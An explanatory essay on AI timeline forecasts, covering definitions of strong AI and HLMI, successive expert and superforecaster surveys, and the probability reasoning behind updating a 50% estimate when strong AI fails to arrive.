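# Whether long-range forecasts of strong AI are worth debating

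## What does a 50-50 estimate of strong AI by 2100 say?

Strong AI means artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Nobody knows when it will arrive, or whether it will, so people who study the question tend to give a probability that it will arrive by a certain year, such as 10% by 2036 or 50% by 2100. Researchers have surveyed computer scientists about the date since 1972. In *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, Brundage (2022) observes that the date is a very common topic of conversation among effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money) and argues that they overrate it.

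Some people are tired of discussing forecasts of strong AI and question why they should continue. Typically, they have put the chance of strong AI by 2100 at about one half for many years, and new arguments have barely changed that estimate. Experts also still disagree. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) in three to five years, according to Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions. According to figures in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters (people with very good records in forecasting contests) in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave AGI only about a 21% chance by 2050.

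Whether that is a fair question depends partly on what "one half by 2100" leaves out, and it leaves out quite a lot.

### What the labels mean

Forecasters seldom use the term "strong AI"; they use other labels, with different thresholds. Philosophers do use the term, but mostly for a thesis that goes back to John Searle, that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind.

AGI is the loosest of these terms. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines it as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks, which could be far fewer than nearly all of them.

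HLMI stands for "high-level machine intelligence" in some surveys and "human-level machine intelligence" in others, and its definition also varies. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, asked about a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity or social skills. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) required unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which adds cost and physical work. The main definition in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) is less demanding, requiring machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

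Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, uses the term for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's leaders, said in 2016 that he meant the term to be more inclusive than AGI, so that a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. His colleague Muehlhauser admits in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it.

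These differences can shift an answer by decades, so a 50% estimate for 2100 is unclear unless it defines strong AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about both HLMI and the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation, although the definitions sound nearly equivalent. Respondents who were asked for probabilities by given years also gave later forecasts than those who were asked for the years matching given probabilities.

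These estimates also depend on conditions. Sandberg and Bostrom told their participants to assume that no global catastrophe halts progress. Someone who gives a 50% chance on that assumption, and thinks there is a 10% chance that such a catastrophe comes first, has an unconditional estimate of about 45%.

### One point on a curve

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A person with a view about when strong AI will arrive has, at least implicitly, a credence for every year. Together these credences make up a probability distribution, which people in this field call a timeline. *F(t)* is the credence that strong AI will have arrived by the end of year *t*. *F* never falls as *t* increases, and it need not reach 1, since strong AI may never arrive. The median year is the year in which *F* reaches one half.

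"50% by 2100" and "my median year is 2100" both mean *F*(2100) = 0.5. This fixes only one point on the curve, and any curve that rises through that point is consistent with the estimate.

Two such curves could both start from zero at the end of 2026. The even curve spreads its 50 percentage points equally over the 74 years to the end of 2100, at about 0.68 points a year. The early curve puts 40 points into the first 20 years, at 2 points a year, and spreads the other 10 over the remaining 54.

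| Chance of arrival by the end of | Even curve | Early curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 7% | 20% |
| 2046 | 14% | 40% |
| 2060 | 23% | 43% |
| 2100 | 50% | 50% |

Two people with these curves would give the same probability of strong AI by 2100, but their probabilities for the next ten or twenty years, the period most present plans cover, would differ by a factor of three.

The hazard rate makes the difference easier to see. It is the chance that strong AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before:

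*h(t)* = [*F(t)* − *F(t − 1)*] / [1 − *F(t − 1)*]

On the even curve, the hazard rate rises from 0.68% in 2027 to about 1.3% in 2100, because the same 0.68 percentage points are a growing share of the remaining probability. On the early curve, it rises from 2% in 2027 to 3.2% in 2046, then drops to about 0.3% the next year. Someone who thinks current methods will either produce strong AI fairly soon or stall has something like the early curve in mind, though presumably with a less abrupt drop. Someone who thinks strong AI needs an unknown number of insights, which could come at any time, might prefer a constant hazard rate. A constant rate of about 0.93% a year also gives a 50% chance by 2100, with a 17% chance by 2046.

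Someone who gives this estimate could also think that if strong AI hasn't arrived by 2100, it will probably arrive in the following century, or that it will probably never arrive.

### Estimates near one half

Well before the current wave of AI, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) put his credence in human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half" in *The Singularity*. By human-level he meant at least as intelligent as an average human, and he measured intelligence by behaviour alone, which let him set aside Searle's doubts about machine minds. He also said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or by about 2040. He attached no number to "surprised", but on any natural reading it implies a low probability by 2040, so most of his probability for human-level AI this century falls between 2040 and 2100.

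Chalmers was cautious because he thought software was the bottleneck. Researchers had to find the right algorithms and nobody had come close, so hardware trends were a poor guide to the date. His main argument, about whether human-level AI would lead to far greater intelligence, assumed only that human-level AI would come within centuries.

The small expert surveys of the same period mostly gave earlier dates. Sandberg and Bostrom polled participants at a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011 and got 35 responses. The median answers were 2028 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. Two respondents implied that HLMI was impossible, and three put the chance that it would ever arrive between 50% and 90%. Of the rest, three quarters gave a 50% chance by 2080 or sooner, so a respondent whose median year was 2100 would have been among the sceptics.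 At another conference that year, James Barrat and Ben Goertzel asked 60 attendees when they expected AGI. Almost 90% said before 2100, according to the wiki *Timeline of AI timelines*.

How much weight can these surveys bear? Not a great deal. Sandberg and Bostrom described theirs as an informal poll of a self-selected group and asked readers to take it with a large grain of salt. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists seven surveys from 2009 to 2013 with median years between 2035 and 2050, which looks like a consensus until one sees where the participants came from. Several of the surveys drew on conferences about AGI, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it and to turn up. (The same people may also know the most about it. The selection effect doesn't show that they were wrong, only that their agreement is weak evidence.)

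In 2021, Karnofsky returned to the subject in *AI Timelines*, giving transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He weighed conflicting lines of evidence. A survey of AI researchers implied roughly 70% by 2100. An estimate of when someone could afford to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest human tasks gave about 80%. A third method, based only on how long people had been trying to build such AI, and with how many researchers and how much computation, gave 20%. The two-thirds figure is Karnofsky's judgement, and another reasonable person could have settled on one half.

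The superforecasters of 2022 make a useful comparison. They put AGI at about 75% by 2100, which is *higher* than Karnofsky's figure. But they had only 21% by 2050, where a straight line between Karnofsky's figures for 2036 and 2060 gives about a third. They were more confident than he was about the century and less confident about its first half. Some of the gap may come from the definitions, since their question turned on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Even so, ranking people by their number for 2100 would get the order for 2050 backwards. (All of these figures are several years old, and many forecasts have moved since.)

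### What the complaint could mean

The person who has had enough of the debate might believe any of these:

- Nobody can know the date.
- Debate will not improve the estimate.
- A better estimate would change no decision.

People slide between them without noticing, but the arguments for and against each are quite different.

The easiest claim to accept is that nobody can know when strong AI will arrive. The page *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939. He was right, but he could not have known that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

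Even if we don't know when AI will arrive, though, some probability estimates are better than others. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013) that nobody should be 70% confident of AI within 30 years, or 70% confident that it is more than 100 years away. MIRI was admitting ignorance of the date, but these limits still rule out many probability distributions.

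Whether debate improves the estimate depends on the forecasters and their methods. MIRI gave reasons for pessimism, noting that experts do well where they get regular feedback, and that a forecaster of the first strong AI gets none until it is too late to learn from it. But it also passed on advice from research on forecasting, such as splitting the question into parts, writing down probabilities that someone can later score, and averaging across forecasters. If none of these methods works, debate is a futile way to find the date, however much the date matters. Szilard's case is an example, and the same page says that the six-year figure would have been very valuable.

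Whether a better estimate would change any decision depends on the choices people face, and the answer could be no even if forecasting were easy. In an article for Nautilus, the philosopher Toby Ord reported that experts think AGI more likely than not within a century, then turned to the risks, for which a rough number was enough. MIRI's case that better estimates would change decisions relied on a very wide disagreement. In a 2009 conversation, Yudkowsky had spoken of one to ten decades, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had answered that a few thousand years seemed more reasonable. Those answers call for different policies. But someone who already gives a 50% chance by 2100 disagrees with the position Aaronson took then, and the remaining question is whether smaller differences, such as between 2040 and 2080, matter in the same way. Brundage doubts that they do. He thinks better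 timelines are important in absolute terms, but that the easy gain was to get people to treat AGI this century as a serious possibility, and that much of this has already been achieved.

The belief that nobody can know the date does not, by itself, support giving up the discussion. To get there one has to add either that the estimate cannot improve or that improving it would make no difference. (People might still enjoy the argument, or learn other things about AI from it, but those are different defences.)

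Brundage's title covers both research and discourse, which are rather different activities, so one could be given up without the other. In casual debate people compare median years, often without saying what they expect to arrive by then or how likely they think other dates are. Research on timelines means building a model or running a survey and publishing the steps, so that critics can find any faulty step. Karnofsky describes moving from debate to research. At first he and his colleagues talked to AI researchers and economists, but found that they couldn't state their own case clearly enough to give critics a fair chance of refuting it. Open Philanthropy then produced technical reports and paid for outside reviews. Machine learning researchers reviewed the report on the cost of a brain-sized model, and economists reviewed the one on explosive growth. Karnofsky thought his case had survived,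 but he granted that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, and that no field of experts was devoted to the question.

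## Have the estimates stayed the same?

In the longest-running series of expert surveys, the year by which researchers gave even odds of machines that can do every task came forward by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by another 18 years over the next two rounds. Other forecasters have also changed their dates, some more than once and not always in the same direction.

### Four rounds of one survey

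Katja Grace has led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times for the research project AI Impacts, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time, she and her colleagues invited researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, they keep the invitation vague about the topic to reduce self-selection by people with strong views on AI risk, and they have kept the questions almost identical. That makes the series unusually good for tracking how forecasts change, even for readers who doubt the dates themselves.

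The main question is about HLMI in its demanding sense, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents should ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They should consider whether such machines would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts them, and assume that science continues without major disruption.

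Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve *Fᵢ(t)* to each person's three points, then average the curves of all *n* respondents:

*G(t)* = [*F₁(t)* + *F₂(t)* + … + *Fₙ(t)*] / *n*

The headline date is the year in which *G* reaches one half. Because *G* is an average, that date can stay the same even when individual forecasters change their estimates in opposite directions.

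| Round | Respondents | 50% for all tasks | Years away | 50% for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | after 2121 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes the first round, which contacted 1,634 researchers, all of whom had published at one of two machine learning conferences, and 21% replied. For the second round, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gave the date as 2059, which became 2060 after the data were cleaned. The 2023 round widened the pool to six venues, and 15% responded. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, gives the results of the fourth round. The team sent 19,874 invitations, about 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people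 it had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, so even the newest figures in the series leave out nearly two years of progress.

As the complaint assumes, the date by which researchers expected a 50% chance of HLMI barely changed between the first two rounds. But that date was getting closer, from 45 years away in 2016 to 38 years away in 2022.

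The steady average may also have hidden growing scepticism among some researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a 2019 survey that went back to some of the 2016 respondents and found that their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. Researchers whom the survey contacted for the first time gave 2060, on its less demanding definition, which looks like no change from 2016.

The estimate then fell by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. An obvious explanation is that researchers revised their views because they were surprised by ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI released between the two surveys. The 2023 survey also had about four times as many respondents, from four extra venues, which could also have changed the result. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a check that found the wider pool made no notable difference.

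The survey asked for dates in two ways, which provides a second check. Respondents who gave probabilities for set years put HLMI 46 years away in 2022 and 34 in 2023, while those who named the years themselves put it 29 and then 17 years away. The results differ by 17 years in both rounds, which is a good reason to distrust either figure as a date. But both fell by 12 years, which makes the shift more believable than the dates themselves.

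Researchers seem to have revised their expectations for the next few years far less than those for the 2040s and 2050s. The 2022 and 2023 rounds both included 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of play. The expected dates became earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average change was one year. The year by which respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI moved from 2029 to 2027. Most of the narrower tasks were already expected in less than ten years, though, so their dates had little room to move.

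### Every task and every occupation

The last column of the table is odd. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, then machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but it was 104 years later in 2022, 69 years later in 2023, and 56 years later in 2024.

No individual respondent need have contradicted himself, because the survey put the two questions to different random groups. But random groups of this size should hold much the same views, so the wording or the setting of the questions must have made most of the difference. *Thousands of AI Authors* offers several possible explanations and doesn't settle on one:

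- Only the question about tasks tells people to assume that nothing disrupts science.
- People who answer the question about occupations first consider four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then name one they expect to be among the last to go. Thinking through hard cases may push their dates back.
- "Occupation" may bring physical work to mind in a way that "task" doesn't.
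- Some people may have answered about when firms would actually replace their workers, although the question asks only what is feasible.

The answers about which jobs would be automated last count slightly against the physical-work explanation. Computing and mathematics came up most often, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, and these are mostly desk jobs. The hard-cases explanation fits these answers better, though nobody has shown that it is right.

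In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether the researchers really expect people to have AI that does everything better than they can and then make little use of it for generations, including generations in which AI does the AI research. It is hard to believe that they do. It seems more likely that many respondents hadn't thought the matter through.

Summaries can make the gap look less strange than it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes HLMI in this survey as the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. The survey actually asked about machines doing every task better than humans. Under the review's weaker definition, a long delay before full automation would be unsurprising.

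Someone who has for years given strong AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 now agrees almost exactly with the 2024 respondents on the occupations question, who reached even odds in 2098. The same estimate would have looked bold in 2022, when the researchers' date was 2164. On the tasks question, 2100 was later than the researchers' date in every round, and the gap has grown from about 40 years to nearly 60. So the field has moved toward this person's unchanged forecast or further away from it, depending on which of the two similar questions the forecast was meant to answer.

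Experts have given dates near 2042 before. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey whose respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI at around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance at 2075. The samples and definitions differ, so the two results don't show that expert opinion moved away from these dates and then returned to them. But they do make it harder to describe the past decade as a steady move from distant dates to near ones.

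### Forecasters who revise in public

Surveys run every year or two miss changes in between. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, updates continuously, and its dates have moved much further than the researchers' dates. Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timeline* reports that the Metaculus forecast has fallen from 50 years away to 5 since 2020. The page is a secondary source with machine-written summaries, and its figures don't fit together well, because it also gives a Metaculus median of November 2027, which was less than two years away when the page was last edited in January 2026.

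This is probably because Metaculus has more than one question about AGI. In late July 2026 its list showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", a more demanding standard. If the wiki's November 2027 date belongs to the weaker question, that forecast slipped by about nine months in half a year. It had moved much earlier since 2020, so this would be a recent reversal.

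Individual forecasters show the same back-and-forth. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) collects the dates of people who have published at least two precise forecasts for roughly the same thing, AI that does most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The author admits that for some of them the shared definition is a stretch. Their movements fall into three periods:

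| Period | Direction of most revisions | Exceptions or examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Earlier | Tamay Besiroglu moved later |
| During 2025 | Later | Benjamin Todd alone moved earlier |
| January to April 2026 | Earlier | Everyone who revised moved this way |

Those who moved later in the middle period include Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland then brought their dates forward again in early 2026, after rapid progress at Anthropic. These people plainly do change their minds. (The sample can't show how common that is, since someone who settled on a number in 2015 and never published another wouldn't appear in it.)

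The later revisions were often modest. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) compared what had happened so far with the same forecasters' *AI 2027* scenario and found that events were unfolding at about 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something expected in two years would take 2.2 to 2.9 years, which is a real miss but still a short timeline.

Their updated forecasts are also conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. That condition has begun to matter because in September 2026 Amodei called for slower development and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told staff he was open to slowing down, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. If companies or governments do slow the work, strong AI will come later than these forecasts imply, but that won't mean the forecasters were wrong about the technology.

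Other people in the field still disagree by decades. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Lifland, whose median for AGI was once around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has publicly argued that AGI is several decades away. Both drew on much the same public evidence.

The meaning of "long" has changed for nearly everyone. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, has observed in an essay that what people now call long timelines are short by older standards. Expert reviews show the same trend. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and finds that every group shortened its estimates in recent years, though it finds none of them especially reliable. People can argue over whether strong AI will arrive in 2031 or 2045 just as heatedly as they once argued over 2045 or 2100,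 so an outsider may think the debate is the same even though both sides now give earlier dates.

### The 2026 panel

The most careful recent forecasts of when AGI will arrive come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters about AGI. Its demanding definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

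In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

A headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" suggests a 50% chance by that year. But the 50% applies only within the 80% of cases in which agreement comes at all. The chance by 2050 is therefore

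0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or roughly 40%. The same multiplication gives the other years.

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches one half between 2050 and 2065, and a straight line between those two points gives about 2057 or 2058. These dates are approximate because the product of two group medians isn't exactly what the median expert would say if asked directly. The error is unlikely to be big enough to make the headline correct.

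The panelists were predicting agreement among themselves, which further complicates the estimates. A system could meet the definition for years before half of them accepted that it did, or they could agree too soon. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, a reader raised this problem about a different question, where the institute had reported forecasts of what panelists would say as if they were plain probabilities. The institute corrected the wording. The new post on AGI states the question as the panelists saw it, but most people who repeat the figures won't.

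In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AGI a 21% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2100. In 2026, the panel's superforecasters gave it an 80% chance before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies a chance of a little over 40% by 2050. The estimate for 2050 roughly doubled in four years, while the estimate for 2100 rose by only about five points.

The comparison is rough because the two groups of superforecasters weren't the same people and didn't answer the same question. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the tournament's experts already gave about 46% by 2050 and 85% by 2100, slightly more than the panel's experts gave four years later. There were at most 15 of them, including specialists in nuclear and biological risk, and they were given a different definition, so it would be rash to conclude that experts have grown more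 sceptical. But these figures give no sign of a large shift towards earlier dates among experts, and most of the change is among the superforecasters.

There is better evidence on how the same people's forecasts have changed, although it concerns the impact of AI and not its date. The panel has twice forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. The averages rose because slightly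 more people moved up by more than one level (15%) than moved down by more than one (11%).

It is common, even among people who forecast regularly, to follow the news for months and end up with about the same estimate, as the complaint describes. The estimates of the group as a whole can still change.

### Disagreement has lasted

The spread of opinion has changed far less than its middle. Grace wrote of the individual curves from the 2022 survey that there are "few times and probabilities that someone doesn't basically endorse". The published band around the average curve was narrower in 2023 only because the survey had four times as many respondents, which made the estimate of the average more precise. The respondents themselves still disagreed widely.

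Background explains some of the differences. In 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found a divide between those at the leading AI companies and those at universities, who were more doubtful about explosive growth. The interviewees agreed that AI could come to improve itself, and 20 of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. They still disagreed about basic questions of timing. (This divide may affect the surveys too. Portfolio notes that the 2024 round probably has too few researchers from those companies, which now publish less at the venues that supply the sample.)

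Experts can disagree widely even on narrower questions that don't depend on how AGI is defined. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

Some of the averages have also stayed nearly the same. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey thought there was roughly an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. According to this argument, AI systems doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median estimate for the chance of explosive progress within two years of HLMI was 20% each time. These estimates barely changed even though the forecast arrival of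 HLMI moved 13 years earlier between one survey and the next.

### Has it already happened?

By 2026 some people had stopped asking when AGI would arrive and begun to argue that it was here. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, hinted in September that Astra, the company's newest model, might mark the start of the AGI era, as Insider.gr reported. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he isn't alone. In early October the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report of the results, gives their answers:

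- 22.3% thought AGI already exists.
- 24.3% expected it within two years.
- 19.4% expected it in three to five years.
- 3.9% thought it could never exist.

The poll had only 103 respondents, who chose to answer an online survey and may not resemble researchers in general. But even if the true share is half as large, a noticeable minority of researchers now think the event has already happened, while the median expert on the 2026 panel expected it around mid-century.

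The definitions account for much of this. Cybernews described AGI as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. "A wide range" sets no exact threshold, so someone impressed by what current systems can do in mathematics and programming could reasonably say that they already qualify. The panel's definition requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation and caps the cost. A researcher could therefore answer "it exists" to Cybernews and "2050" to the Forecasting Research Institute without contradiction.

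They can't account for all of it, because respondents who read the same definition in the Cybernews poll disagreed about what AGI still requires. Of those respondents, 52.4% thought it needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods are enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Someone who believes a breakthrough is necessary can be impressed by every new model without changing their forecast, while someone who thinks current methods are enough has reason to move theirs earlier each time a model improves.

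## What does it mean when a credence stays put for years?

Someone who has put strong AI by 2100 at one half since 2010 may have reasoned perfectly well all along. But it can't be that nothing happened. Sixteen years went by without strong AI, and on most views that alone should have pulled the estimate down slightly. Either other evidence pushed it back up, or the person stopped checking. (Some of the researchers in the Cybernews poll would say that strong AI is already here, which would settle the matter differently.)

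### What the rules of probability allow

A rational credence has no expected drift. If someone knows that next year's evidence will leave them, on average, at 60%, they have no reason to wait and should be at 60% now. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky states the general rule: the average of a person's possible later credences, each weighted by its chance of coming about, must equal their present credence. For a hypothesis *H* and a piece of evidence *E* that may or may not turn up,

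*P(H)* = *P(E)* × *P(H | E)* + *P(not E)* × *P(H | not E)*,

where *P(H | E)* is the credence in *H* after seeing *E*. Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule is a witch trial in which the accused proved her guilt by running away and also proved it by staying. If flight makes guilt more likely, staying has to make it less likely.

People can sometimes predict which way their minds will change, even when the average change they should expect is zero. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher then at Open Philanthropy, makes this point in *Predictable Updating about AI Risk* (2023). Suppose someone is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They can be 99% sure that their credence is about to rise. But it would rise by only one point, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the average change is zero.

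The rule also limits how often a credence can grow. If a credence *c* has a chance *q* of becoming *x* times as large, that outcome alone contributes *q* × *xc* to the average future credence. That average can't exceed *c*, so *q* can't exceed 1/*x*. Carlsmith uses this against people who give very low probabilities to an AI catastrophe, since someone at 1% should be at least 90% sure of never reaching 10%. The limit hardly constrains someone at 50%, who could even be certain of ending up at 10% or 90%, as long as the two were equally likely. So a rational credence of 50% may move a great deal, although nobody can say in advance that it will move up or down on average.

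The rule has exceptions, such as Carlsmith's example of people with a fear of flying. They know that their estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise it beforehand, because they don't trust the later estimate. The philosopher Kevin Dorst goes further and argues that it can be rational to expect one's beliefs to move in a particular direction, and he applies this idea to political polarisation. The post *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard rule against him.

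### Sixteen years without strong AI

Suppose that in 2010 someone gave strong AI a 50% chance by the end of 2100, with a constant hazard rate *h*. The chance of getting through all 90 years without it was then one half:

(1 − *h*)⁹⁰ = 0.5, so *h* ≈ 0.77% a year.

At the end of 2026, 74 of those years remain. If the person has learned nothing except that strong AI hasn't arrived, *h* is the same as before, and the chance of getting through the remaining years without it is

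(1 − *h*)⁷⁴ = 0.5^(74/90) ≈ 0.566.

The chance of strong AI by 2100 is therefore 1 − 0.566, or about 43%.

If the person had spread the 50 percentage points evenly over the 90 years, each year would have had about 0.56 points. Removing the 8.9 points for the first 16 years leaves 41.1 for the rest of the century and the original 50 for later or never. The new estimate is 41.1 / (41.1 + 50), or about 45%.

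To return to one half, the person needs other, favourable evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if strong AI arrives by 2100 than if it doesn't. With the constant hazard rate, the odds have fallen to 0.434 / 0.566, or 0.77, so returning to even odds takes a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.77, or 1.3. With the even spread, it takes 50 / 41.1, or 1.2.

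That isn't much. A single tip from someone who is right 57% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. But these are both fairly flat curves, and other people who said 50% in 2010 needed far more evidence, or almost none:

| Curve in 2010 | Estimate at the end of 2026 | Likelihood ratio needed to stay at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points by 2040, 45 points after | 49% | 1.06 |
| Even spread | 45% | 1.2 |
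| Constant hazard rate | 43% | 1.3 |
| 40 points by 2030, 10 points after | 26% | 2.8 |

Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, so his curve was something like the one in the top row, and he could have kept the same estimate with almost no new evidence. A person with the curve in the bottom row expected strong AI soon or probably not at all this century. If they still say 50%, either they have seen something quite impressive since 2010 or their estimate is out of date.

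All this depends on the deadline staying fixed. Someone who gives a 50% chance of strong AI *within the next 90 years*, and is sure the hazard rate is constant, can repeat that forecast every year, because the deadline moves forward a year each time.

### Empty drawers

People find this kind of updating surprisingly hard. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) gave students a problem in which there is an 80% chance that an assistant put a letter in a desk, and each of the desk's eight drawers is equally likely to hold it. Someone opens the drawers one at a time and keeps finding nothing. The problem was to work out how likely the letter is to be in the desk at all, and how likely it is to be in the next drawer.

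For *n* drawers, an initial chance *L₀* that the letter is in the desk, and *i* empty drawers so far, the two hopes are

in the desk: *L₀*(*n* − *i*) / (*n* − *L₀i*)

in the next drawer: *L₀* / (*n* − *L₀i*)

| Empty drawers | In the desk | In the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

The long-run hope falls while the short-run hope rises. One student saw why without the formulas, by treating the 20% chance that the letter was elsewhere as two more drawers that nobody could open. That makes ten possible places at the start. After four drawers turn out to be empty, six places remain, four of them in the desk.

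The even spread from 2010 is the same problem with 90 drawers in the desk and 90 out of reach. After 16 empty drawers, 74 of the remaining 164 are in the desk, which gives the 45% again. The chance for the next year has risen slightly, from 1 in 180 to 1 in 164. A person can therefore become less confident that strong AI will arrive this century and more watchful for it next year without contradicting themselves.

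Only 12 of the 61 students got both directions right, and none gave a fully correct set of numbers. Nineteen kept the long-run hope constant. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Falk and her colleagues think such students treated the probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, when it was a measure of what they knew. Ten answers put the chance at fifty-fifty, apparently to mean "I don't know", although the problem supplied other figures.

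Drawing a desk with two locked drawers helped, and 18 of 54 students in a new group solved the problem. But none of the 54 could solve a version with the same arithmetic about waiting for a late bus that might have stopped running. Waiting for strong AI is more like waiting for the bus, since the years pass without anyone opening a drawer.

Years also needn't be equally likely. Suppose that in 2000 several people were 90% sure that strong AI would come eventually, and that they all expected it around 2050 but for different reasons. One thought it needed a single unpredictable discovery, with an average wait of 50 years. Another thought it needed five such discoveries in a row, with the same average wait in total. Someone else had a bell curve centred on 2050, with about two thirds of the probability between 2040 and 2060. If strong AI keeps failing to arrive, their confidence that it will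 ever come should fall like this:

| No strong AI by | One discovery | Five discoveries | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 83% | 88% | 90% |
| 2050 | 77% | 80% | 82% |
| 2070 | 69% | 61% | 17% |
| 2099 | 55% | 22% | under 0.1% |

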